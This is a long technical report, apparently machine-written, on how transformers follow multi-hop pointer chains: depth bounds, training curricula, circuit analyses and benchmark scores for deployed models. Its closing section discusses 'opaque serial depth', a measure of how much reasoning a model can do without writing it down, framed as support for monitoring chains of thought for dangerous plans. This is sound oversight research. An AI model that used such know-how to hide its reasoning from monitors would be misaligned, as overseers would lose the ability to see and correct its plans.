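| 6 | 1,206,528 | 16 | 5 |

The six-layer limit could be higher, because the experiment included no chains longer than 16 hops. The two-layer network solved the ordinary one-hop induction-head task but got at least 10% of the answers wrong at every chain length above one hop.

These thresholds reflect what the networks learned within 100,000 training steps. The depth bounds don't explain them, because the networks were wider than their input was long. A single position could in principle have collected the whole string, and no theorem rules out a shallow solution.

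Extra width partly made up for missing layers. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but the wider three-layer network has 2.4 million parameters, while the four-layer network that performed about as well has 0.8 million.

Networks that were too shallow still did better than chance. The four-layer network got 61% of the answers wrong on 16-hop chains, while random guessing among four letters would get 75% wrong. Sanford and colleagues suspect that the small alphabet and the network's large width let it make statistical guesses without following the chain.

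### What the attention heads do

The doubling construction makes a specific prediction about where each layer should look. Sanford and colleagues compared this with the attention maps of the six-layer network on a 16-hop example:

| Layer | Doubling construction | A head in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous token | previous token |
| 2 | 1 hop back | 1 hop back |
| 3 | 1 hop back | 1 hop back |
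| 4 | 2 hops back | 2 hops back |
| 5 | 4 hops back | 3 hops back |
| 6 | 8 hops back | 8 hops back |

Each of these heads put nearly all its weight on a single position. To check that the match wasn't specific to one string, Sanford and colleagues measured how closely each head's attention map agreed with the j-hop pointer map for each j, averaged over ten strings. In the four-layer network on 4-hop chains, heads in layers 2 and 3 followed one-hop pointers and a head in layer 4 followed two-hop pointers, as in the construction. On 16-hop chains, which this network couldn't solve, a head in layer 2 still followed one-hop pointers, but no head in a later layer matched any pointer map well.

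The six-layer network also differed from the construction in that one head in its last layer attended one, three, five or seven hops back, depending on how many hops the task required. A fixed doubling scheme reaches only hop counts that are powers of two, so this adjustable head may be how the network handled other chain lengths.

This evidence is correlational, since it compares attention maps without switching off any heads. The learned method also depends on how much data the network had. When Sanford and colleagues trained on only 3,000 different strings, reusing them throughout, the error rates were nearly as low as with fresh strings. With 1,000 strings, most of the networks overfitted. The six-layer network still did fairly well on 3-hop chains, but it used heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 that each followed one hop. Following one hop per layer is slower, and the extra depth helped because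 it gave the network enough layers to do this.

### Why long chains alone may not be enough

Every network in these experiments trained on a mixture that included very short chains. Wang and colleagues report that Sanford and colleagues found training difficult without them. To find out why, Wang and colleagues studied their own task, which alternates k permutation tables given in the input with k hidden ones. The input tables are random for each example, while the hidden tables stay the same and the network has to learn them.

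The difficulty is that a partly correct solution earns almost no credit. Suppose a learner has a guess for every hidden table, and the guess for table i is right in a_i of its n entries. It follows from a formula in Wang and colleagues' proof that the learner's final answers are right with probability

1/n + (1 − 1/n) · Π_i (a_i − 1)/(n − 1).

With n = 10, a learner that has half of every table right is 50% accurate with one hidden table, 13.5% with four and 10.0002% with sixteen. Random guessing gives 10%. A random permutation matches the true one in one entry on average, and a table with a_i = 1 makes the whole product zero. A learner could therefore know fifteen of the sixteen tables perfectly and still do no better than chance if it had only one entry of the last table right.

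To turn this into a theorem, Wang and colleagues used the statistical-query model, in which a learner sees only averages over all examples, not individual ones. In each query, it chooses a function of the input and the answer, along with a tolerance τ, and receives the function's average with an adversarially chosen error of at most τ. They proved that, to get an error rate well below one half, such a learner needs either n^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as n^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k.

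The proof constructs a huge collection of possible hidden tables whose answers are almost uncorrelated. Any single query can distinguish only a few tables from the rest. Zero is an acceptable reply for all the others, so after a moderate number of queries the learner still can't tell which tables are the true ones.

Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the learner's computation is exponential in k either way. About kn log n examples contain enough information to identify the hidden tables, but a statistical-query learner can't extract it efficiently.

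Gradient descent resembles a statistical-query learner because each gradient averages a function of the input and the answer over the examples. Wang and colleagues call the connection heuristic. The theorem allows an adversary to pick the worst error every time, but the error in a real gradient comes from random sampling, so real training could do better than the bound suggests.

The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the plain k-hop task. The rule in that task is the same in every training run, so a learner in the statistical-query model could output the right function without making any queries. A network trained only on long chains may still struggle for a similar reason, because learning one hop correctly barely improves its answers until it has learned the others, but nobody has proved this for the plain task.

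### How easier examples help

Training on short chains rewards the network for partial solutions. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn a k-hop task in polynomial time if training progresses through chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k hops. Each stage trains one more layer of a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers.

In the first stage, the answer comes from a lookup in one hidden table followed by a lookup in one input table. Exactly one of the input tokens that the position can read always holds the answer. This token is an entry in that input table, and the hidden table determines which one. Other tables may contain the same value, but in random places. On average, the gradient therefore raises attention on the right entry and cancels out elsewhere. One large step is enough for layer 1 to learn all the hidden tables. In the second stage, the one-hop pointers are already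 learned, so layer 2 only has to learn to join pairs of them. Each later stage again doubles the number of hops the model can follow.

The proof needs on the order of k⁴n⁶ examples in each stage, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of hops k multiplies this requirement by 16, whereas it would square a requirement of the form n^k.

Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for training on all these chain lengths at once, so the network doesn't need to see the stages in order. A layer that hasn't learned anything yet spreads its attention evenly, so its output contains no information about where a pointer leads. The layers above it therefore receive almost no gradient. Layer 1 learns first, from the one-hop examples, and each later layer can learn once the one below it has finished.

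Both proofs simplify training considerably. They fix the matrices that determine what each head copies and where it writes the result, so the network only has to learn where each head attends. If those matrices started at zero and had to be learned, their average gradient would also be zero. The proofs also use a separate output layer for each chain length and assume that k is a power of two.

Including problems with fewer hops also helped a more ordinary network. Wang and colleagues found that a standard encoder transformer trained with the Adam optimizer learned nothing useful from 4-hop examples alone, but learned the 4-hop task from 100,000 examples spread evenly over one, two and four hops.

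### Facts stored in the weights

Training gets harder when the facts aren't in the prompt. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers, 12 heads and a width of 768) from scratch on text about a fictional world of 500 people and 20 relations. It included every fact, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", along with questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The test questions used new combinations of the same facts, and the networks had to answer in a single pass.

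The people formed five tiers of 100. Each relation led from a person to someone in the next tier, and every question started in the bottom tier. This gives 100 · 20^k possible questions with k hops. For each chain length, the table shows the smallest number of k-hop training questions that Yao and colleagues found sufficient for at least 80% accuracy:

| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
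| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Trained on k-hop questions only | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Easier questions mixed in | – | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Easier questions first | – | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Yao and colleagues found that the 4-hop task needed about 100 times as many training questions as the 2-hop task. Accuracy on the 4-hop task was 100% with 2 million questions but 6.3% with half as many. The factor of 100 is approximate because they tried only one amount for two hops, 20,000 questions, and fewer might have been enough. The share of all possible questions needed fell from at most 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four. With 10 relations instead of 20, the 4-hop task needed 20 times as much data as the 2-hop task. Larger networks, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed just as much data.

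A curriculum that started with 2-hop questions before adding longer ones reduced the number of 4-hop questions from 100 times the 2-hop budget to 5 times. It also used 32,000 2-hop and 100,000 3-hop questions, so the total number of training questions fell by less, from two million to 232,000, a factor of about nine.

On the 4-hop task, simply mixing in the easier questions halved the requirement with 10 relations but didn't help with 20. The theorem of Wang and colleagues would suggest a better result for mixtures. Part of the reason may be that Yao and colleagues' network had a single output layer for all chain lengths and had to learn everything from scratch.

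Yao and colleagues attribute the large amount of training data needed to the number of possible relation combinations. When they allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the network learned 4-hop questions from the basic 20,000 training questions. But fixing the first two relations also means that each of the 100 starting people always leads to the same person after two hops, so the network could memorize those hops as a single table. The remaining problem has 40,000 possible questions, the same number as the 2-hop task.

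### One hop after another

The network that learned 4-hop questions worked through the hops in order. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the people along the chain from the network's internal states. The classifiers could reliably identify all of them only at the last position before the answer.

They then tested whether the network used this information. At one layer, they replaced the state of the last position with the state from another question whose chain differed in only one person. If the probability of the right answer fell, the answer had depended on that person's identity at that layer. Replacing the first person on the chain had the largest effect in layer 1, replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and replacing later people had an effect in deeper layers.

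In the network trained only on 4-hop questions, the lookups for the first three hops appeared together, around step 17,000 of 40,000. This fits the idea that one correct lookup does little to reduce the loss until the others are in place. The network trained with the curriculum learned its lookups one at a time and kept the earlier ones.

Experiments with shallower networks are less conclusive about how fast the depth has to grow. On the data set with 10 relations, accuracy in percent was as follows:

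| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

At a 90% accuracy threshold, 2-, 3- and 4-hop questions need three, four and five layers respectively, which looks like one more layer for each added hop. Pointer doubling would need three, four and four layers. The two patterns differ only for 4-hop questions with four layers, where the network reached 83% accuracy, so the replacement experiments are better evidence for hop-by-hop lookup than the accuracy figures.

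### A depth bound for stored facts

Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, under an assumption about attention. In this report's notation, with m for the width, their bound is

L ≥ k/(8mHp).

It holds for some choice of relations if there are at least k + 2 people. It assumes that the positions the heads attend to may depend on the relations in the question but not on the person named in the question.

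The proof is another communication argument. Alice holds the relations, which come first in the question, and Bob holds the person's name. Because of the causal mask, nothing computed at Alice's tokens depends on the name. By assumption, the attention weights don't depend on it either, so Alice can compute her share of every head's output in every layer without hearing from Bob. She sends him these shares for the question's last four tokens, which start with the name, using 4LmHp bits. Bob can then find the answer for any person, so Alice's message must encode the whole composed relation.

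The last step is to find relations that can be combined in many different ways, and two are enough. The first relation moves everybody one place around a circle, except for one special person who stays put. The second sends the first person in the circle to the special person and leaves everyone else unchanged. Sequences of k hops that never apply the second relation twice in a row give at least 1.5^k different results. Alice therefore needs at least k/2 bits, which proves the bound.

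For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, 8mHp is 8 · 768 · 12 · 16 = 1,179,648, so a 12-layer network could violate the bound only on questions with more than 14 million hops. Each head in GPT-2 outputs 64 numbers instead of 768, and using 64 lowers the threshold to about 1.2 million hops. GPT-2's context holds at most 1,024 tokens, enough for roughly 340 relations at three tokens each. The bound therefore doesn't limit networks of this size in practice, and it doesn't explain why the trained networks needed four or five layers for four hops.

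Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way that making attention depend on the person would help. The mechanism they found seems compatible with the assumption, since a layer can select the next relation by its position in the question. They leave open whether the bound holds without it.

### Why stored facts don't allow the same shortcut

Doubling works on a k-hop string because every pointer has its own position. A question about stored facts contains only one person and a list of relations. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", Jennifer's instructor, Robert, has no position, so the network can't look up his teacher until it has identified him. Adding layers at the existing positions doesn't change this.

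The network could instead combine the relations first. At the word "instructor", it has access to the earlier word "teacher", so it could represent the relation "teacher of the instructor of" there. But the person's name comes later in the question, so this representation has to be a table with an entry for every person, whereas a k-hop string needs only one pointer per position. For 100 people, the table takes about 664 bits, which would fit into 768 numbers of 16 bits each. For a million people, it takes about 20 million bits, which would not fit.

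The network could also memorize combined facts in its weights. In the world with 20 relations, 4-hop questions draw on 8,000 single facts. Answering them in two lookups of two hops each would require storing 80,000 two-hop facts. Each further doubling of the hops per lookup increases the storage by a much larger factor, and answering all four hops in one lookup would require storing the answers to all 16 million questions.

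Logarithmic depth is therefore possible for stored facts if the world is small enough, but it requires much more storage or much richer messages between positions. Wang and colleagues' task avoids this problem, even though half of its tables are hidden, because each hidden table is followed by one in the input. Layer 1 can use the hidden table to select an entry in the input, and after that every pointer has a position.

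The tiers in Yao and colleagues' data make hop-by-hop lookup easier than it would be in ordinary language. Every question starts in the bottom tier, so the network needs each fact at only one point in the chain and can store it in a suitable layer. A real fact, such as someone's birthplace, might be the first step of one question and the third of another. A network might have to store that fact in more than one layer to answer both questions in a single pass.

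### Circuits that compete during training

A prompt can also contain a fact that the network has already memorized. The network can then get the answer from the prompt or from its weights, and these two mechanisms compete during training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this competition in transformers without feed-forward layers.

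Their main tool is a symmetry argument. If the training data looks the same after the tokens are renamed consistently and the blocks of text are shifted, the average gradient must have the same symmetry. A network whose weights start in a certain small, symmetric family therefore stays in it. For a two-layer network with one head per layer, the family has 28 dimensions, and training mainly changes four of them:

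- how strongly the head in layer 1 attends to the previous token
- how strongly the head in layer 2 matches the current token with the tokens that layer 1 copied
- how strongly the output depends on what layer 2 found
- how strongly the output follows a memorized association with the current token

The first three together form an induction head, and the fourth is stored knowledge. A network that could change only these four numbers learned in almost the same way as an unrestricted one.

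Stored knowledge develops first because it requires only one change, while an induction head requires three that work together. Once the network has memorized the common associations, it answers many examples correctly, and these no longer contribute to learning the induction head. Musat and colleagues proved that this multiplies the average gradient for the induction head by

r + (1 − r)v,

where r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network can't memorize, and v is the share of common tokens whose continuation in the prompt differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head receives only about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient is about b times as large.

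The k-hop experiments avoid this competition because each string uses new letter pairings, leaving nothing to memorize. In ordinary text, memorizing facts and looking them up in the prompt are both useful. Musat and colleagues' formula predicts that a network will learn to use the prompt more slowly if its training text rarely contradicts or goes beyond what it has memorized.

Induction heads can also compete with one another. A three-layer network with one head per layer can form an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and found sharp boundaries between the values that led to different versions. The outcome didn't depend only on which version started out strongest. The version in layers 1 and 2 did best when a connection belonging to the version in layers 2 and 3 also started out strong, perhaps because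 the version in layers 2 and 3 held back the one in layers 1 and 3.

Musat and colleagues used the same method to study what deeper networks learned when trained on two-hop chains. They expressed the learned weights in terms of these simple actions and removed every component that didn't affect accuracy. The remaining circuits contained the connections needed for the two lookups and a few helper components that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A method that identifies only which heads matter would miss these helper components.

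These results come from simplified networks. Like those of Wang and colleagues, the proofs fix what each head copies. They don't show that a network starting outside the symmetric family will move towards it, although the weights did so in the experiments.

### Learning to search a graph

If a network writes down each hop, training scores every step separately, so the problem of partial credit doesn't arise. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this for trees. The prompt lists a tree's edges in random order, along with its root and a goal node. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the path from the goal up to the root is a pointer chain.

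Yang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with one head, trained by gradient descent, learns to write out the path from the goal up to the root, and that it also works on new trees. Writing the path from the root down to the goal is harder, because a node can have several children and only one of them leads to the goal. With two heads, the network learns to write the upward path first and then reverse it. One head finds the next node, while the other detects when the path has reached the root and switches direction. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues, in which a deeper transformer was trained to write only the downward path and traced the path from the goal towards the root inside its layers.

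General graphs also contain dead ends and cycles. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which keeps moving to an unvisited neighbour and backtracks when there is none. The transformer writes down each node it visits, so its output records where it has been.

For a graph with n nodes and on the order of n² edges, they proved that a single layer needs size Hdp of at least order n², even to find just the one edge that leaves the current node. The proof, like the one for the one-hop task, is a reduction from INDEX. Ignoring constants, the 32-head layer from the earlier sections reaches this limit at about 770 nodes and 65,000 edges, or a prompt of nearly 200,000 tokens. With two layers, a size of order n log n is enough for the whole search. The first layer copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node, much as in an induction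 head. The size can't be much smaller than n, because the network has to distinguish 2^n possible sets of visited nodes.

More layers let the network look further ahead before it chooses a branch. Ma and Sojoudi constructed transformers with L ≥ 3 layers that can recognize a branch leading to the target within 1 + 2^(L−3) steps, which is two steps with three layers, nine with six and 513 with twelve. After one layer has gathered each node's neighbours, every further layer doubles the search radius, as in pointer doubling. This doesn't guarantee a shorter search, since the target may lie beyond that radius on every branch available to the network.

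Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to graphs it hasn't seen. Their proof uses gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a curriculum that treats all node names alike. As in Musat and colleagues' analysis, this symmetry keeps the weights in a small family simple enough to analyse. The proof covers only the two-layer transformer, so it remains open whether training deeper networks would produce the exponential look-ahead they can represent.

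## Multi-hop retrieval in deployed language models

Deployed language models follow far fewer pointers in a single pass than their depth allows. In tests from 2026, the best open models were reliable up to about three hops when the prompt contained all the facts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on a lookup task with up to ten hops. At one hop per layer, a 61-layer transformer could follow 60 hops, and with pointer doubling it could follow any chain that fits in its prompt. Something other than depth must therefore cause most of the shortfall.

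### Scores by number of hops

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off. In the task closest to pointer chasing, the prompt listed a chain of up to six facts from Wikidata and asked for the entity at the end. Invented names replaced the real ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so a six-hop prompt had about 100 facts. A model that picked the end of a chain at random would be right about 6% of the time.

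The same models also received random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes, written as a list of about 80 edges, and had to name any node exactly k hops from a starting node. This is harder than following pointers, because a node has three neighbours on average and the model has to exclude nodes that a shorter path reaches. Random answers would score roughly 14% for two hops and 25% for three, because those are the shares of nodes at each distance.

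Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a complete table for every hop, such as one listing the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year, so each hop only required matching a string. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) The scores below come from prompts that repeated the question and the tables.

A much shorter test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) has seven sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and the question. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

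The table shows the percentage of correct answers in these four tests:

| Test | Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact chains with decoys | Kimi | at least 94 | 100 | 99 | 81 | 58 | 29 |
| Random graph, name a node | Kimi, DeepSeek, Nemotron | 99–100 | 9–40 | 12–24 | – | – | – |
| Repeated lookup tables | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 100 | 100 | over 75 | – | – |
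| Seven sentences | models with 8 billion parameters | 99–100 | about 33 | – | – | – | – |

On the fact chains, DeepSeek and Nemotron also scored at least 94% up to three hops, but DeepSeek fell to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. On the graphs, the other 12 models followed the same pattern as these three, although they ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task without reasoning tokens, including those with ten hops, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

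The models produced all these scores without writing out their reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares answers with and without written reasoning, but on mathematics and code rather than retrieval. Without a chain of thought, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 45.5% for problems with one equation to 15.4% for problems with seven or more. With a chain of thought, it stayed between 82% and 88%. Problems with more equations are probably also harder in other ways, so the number of dependent steps may explain only part of the decline.

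### Comparison with the two predictions

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, enough to follow 60 pointers at one hop per layer. If the number of hops covered doubles with each layer, 22 layers are enough for any k-hop chain in a prompt of a million tokens. The measured limits are far below both predictions.

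The scores also can't show whether a model follows one hop per layer or uses doubling. Ten hops, the most in any of these tests, take 11 layers with the first method and six with the second, and large models have many more than 11 layers. To tell the two methods apart, a test would need chains with more hops than the model has layers, such as 100 hops for a 61-layer model.

Kimi's scores suggest some limit on chain length. If every hop had the same small chance of going wrong, 99% accuracy at three hops would imply about 98% at six, but Kimi scored 29%, so the chance of error per hop rose as the chain got longer. However, the number of facts in the prompt also doubled, from about 50 to about 100, so some of the decline may come from the additional decoys.

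The seven-sentence test is the clearest case of a failure that limited depth can't explain. Sanford and colleagues showed experimentally that a three-layer network with about 600,000 parameters can learn two hops on random strings. The models that failed the seven-sentence test had more than 10,000 times as many parameters. They could also retrieve a single birth year almost perfectly, so they could read a prompt of this length.

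Another sign is that models do better with extra tokens that contain no information. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after questions about facts that models know from training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but they pass through the same layers as the rest of the prompt. If a model can answer a question with them, it already had enough layers for that question.

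### Why models fall short of their depth

A likely cause is training, since ordinary text may rarely reward a model for doing several dependent lookups before predicting the next word, and models that can write a chain of thought have less need to learn this. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that two-hop reasoning without written steps emerges late and that larger models with more data may do better. Experiments by Yao and colleagues on small networks also fit this explanation, since each extra hop required far more training data.

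Decoys in the prompt are another cause, but training can overcome them. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on the two-chain problems on which pretrained models had only guessed. It also guessed between the chains for a long time, until its accuracy suddenly jumped to 100%. Their circuit analysis explains how the network first learned to choose randomly among the candidates and later to ignore the wrong ones. Because the network was small, the study doesn't show that large pretrained models use the same mechanism.

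Long prompts can cause errors, but length can't explain failures on inputs as short as seven sentences or 80 edges. The order of the text may matter more, because the causal mask prevents the model from using a question at the end of the prompt when it processes the facts before it. Repeating the prompt avoids this problem, which may be why Opus 4.5 did so well on repeated tables.

A deployed model also can't use all its layers to follow pointers, because it needs some to combine word pieces into names, identify the relation each sentence states and prepare its output. In hybrid models, such as recent versions of Kimi and Nemotron, the total layer count further overstates how many exact lookups the model can chain.

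*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the second half of a model's layers contributed much less than the first half, and skipping later layers changed the predictions less. The earlier work found no evidence that later layers combine partial results on multi-hop questions. But it averaged over all the tokens in the generated answers, which could hide large effects of the later layers on a few tokens.

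### Recalled facts and shortcuts

Models do much worse when they have to recall the facts. Detkov and colleagues tested Kimi, DeepSeek and Nemotron only on questions for which the model knew every individual fact. From memory, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) similarly reports that models could combine two newly learned synthetic facts without a chain of thought if both appeared in the same prompt or training document, but not if they had learned them separately.

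GPT-6 Astra is better at this than its predecessors. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. One group of questions starts from a city, finds the inventor whose name its airport bears, counts the letters in the surname and asks for the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the city, and each adds a lookup to the one before:

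| Starting point in the question | Astra, % correct | Sol, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The last capital city along the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same city, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same city, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once. Subramani suggests this may give the model several chances to retrieve a stored fact. A looped transformer can return to a fact stored in an early layer after a later layer has found the entity needed to look it up, which an ordinary transformer can't do. Subramani's suggestion remains a hypothesis because nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an otherwise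 identical model without loops.

A model can answer correctly without following every hop. It may have memorized a connection between the start and the end, or guessed from names that fit together. Detkov and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing chains in which non-neighbouring entities were directly linked. Even so, at six hops, the models scored 36% to 71% when the prompt stated the facts with their real names, compared with 4% to 29% when it used invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. A high score on a realistic document may therefore overstate how well a model follows arbitrary pointers.

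Researchers also can't be certain that a closed model answered in a single pass. The tests of Astra rely on OpenAI's interface, which reported zero reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the interface showing it, which would make its scores too high.

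### Attention heads that resolve descriptions

Multi-hop questions often describe an intermediate entity without naming it, as in "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?" In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that connect such a description to the right entity in the prompt. They analysed Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and 1,152 heads, as it processed the passages and the question, before it generated any tokens.

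For each word of the question, entities were ranked by how much of a head's output came from the places where the passages mention them. The eight heads that ranked the right entity highest on 600 test prompts were selected as "addressing heads". All eight are in layers 18 to 22. On 400 new prompts, they ranked the right entity first 59% of the time.

The model's answers depend on these heads. Replacing each head's output with its average lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 19.7% on two-hop questions that described the intermediate entity, but only from 62.5% to 53.6% on questions that named it. Switching off eight random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

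For questions with three and four hops, Liu and colleagues included the necessary passages in a set of ten and checked whether each intermediate entity was among the five highest-scoring candidates. The second of the two intermediate entities in three-hop questions was in the top five for 85.3% of questions when the researchers took its highest score at any word of the question. When they used only the scores at the last word, where the answer would begin, the rate fell to 52.3%. For the third intermediate entity in four-hop questions, it fell from 85.0% to 36.2%. These drops show that much of the information about later entities is at the words that describe them rather than at the end of the question. They don't measure a loss of accuracy, because the model was the same in both cases.

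This differs from the networks that Yao and colleagues trained on stored facts, where the whole chain could be read reliably only at the last position. Pointer doubling also spreads intermediate results over many positions. But the measurements don't establish that Qwen3-4B uses doubling, because they don't show the order in which it resolves the entities or whether it joins pointers that each cover several hops. Five layers would also be enough to resolve two or three entities one after another.

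Some of the matches may not involve a chain. In a phrase like "the birthplace of the author of", the words for the later hop come first, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to the words that follow. If the passages mention only one birthplace, a head could find it from those words without identifying the author. This may partly explain the high rates at later hops.

### Opaque serial depth

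Researchers who monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of dangerous plans need to know how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure of this, called opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points, such as written tokens, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

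Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Most of the depth comes from adding up many numbers. A sum of n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum prompt lengths, the bounds are as follows:

| Model | Calculated by hand | Calculated by a program |
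|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's figures are higher because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. Prompt length has little effect. The formula for the 1B model is 4,370 + 8 · log₂ N steps, so a full prompt of 32,768 tokens adds 120 steps.

The figures depend on what counts as one step. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit values as a single step and set stricter rules for which tokens count as readable. With these larger steps and a more tightly optimized circuit, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps. Each of the model's 26 layers takes 73 to 79 steps, and producing the output token takes another 32.

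These numbers don't count hops. At one hop per layer, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B could follow 25 pointers, and each would use more than 70 of the 1,954 steps. A circuit built only for the k-hop task would need far fewer. It can look up a pointer in 16 steps, using one to compare the pointer with all 32,768 positions at once and 15 to combine the results. Finding the first hop, doubling the number of hops up to 15 times and reading the answer then takes fewer than 300 steps for any chain that fits in the prompt. The upper bound for Gemma 3 1B therefore doesn't rule out following any such chain, but it also gives no reason to expect that the trained model can follow even two hops.

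A model can also have a high opaque serial depth because of operations unrelated to retrieval. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly normalizing just 16 numbers accounts for 12,200 steps on the longest path. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, since such a small calculation can't hide dangerous reasoning.

The choice of readable points can matter even more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that refines many tokens in parallel over several rounds. The model's upper bound is 23,571 if the states passed between rounds count as readable and 608,016 if they don't. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a bound of 21,235.

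Developers can calculate the measure before they train a model, whereas they can only count hops afterwards. But a small change in depth can accompany a large change in ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, if those were shallower than GPT-4. The extra depth could have contributed to Astra's better scores, but even an ordinary 11-layer transformer is deep enough for the ten hops in the lookup test.
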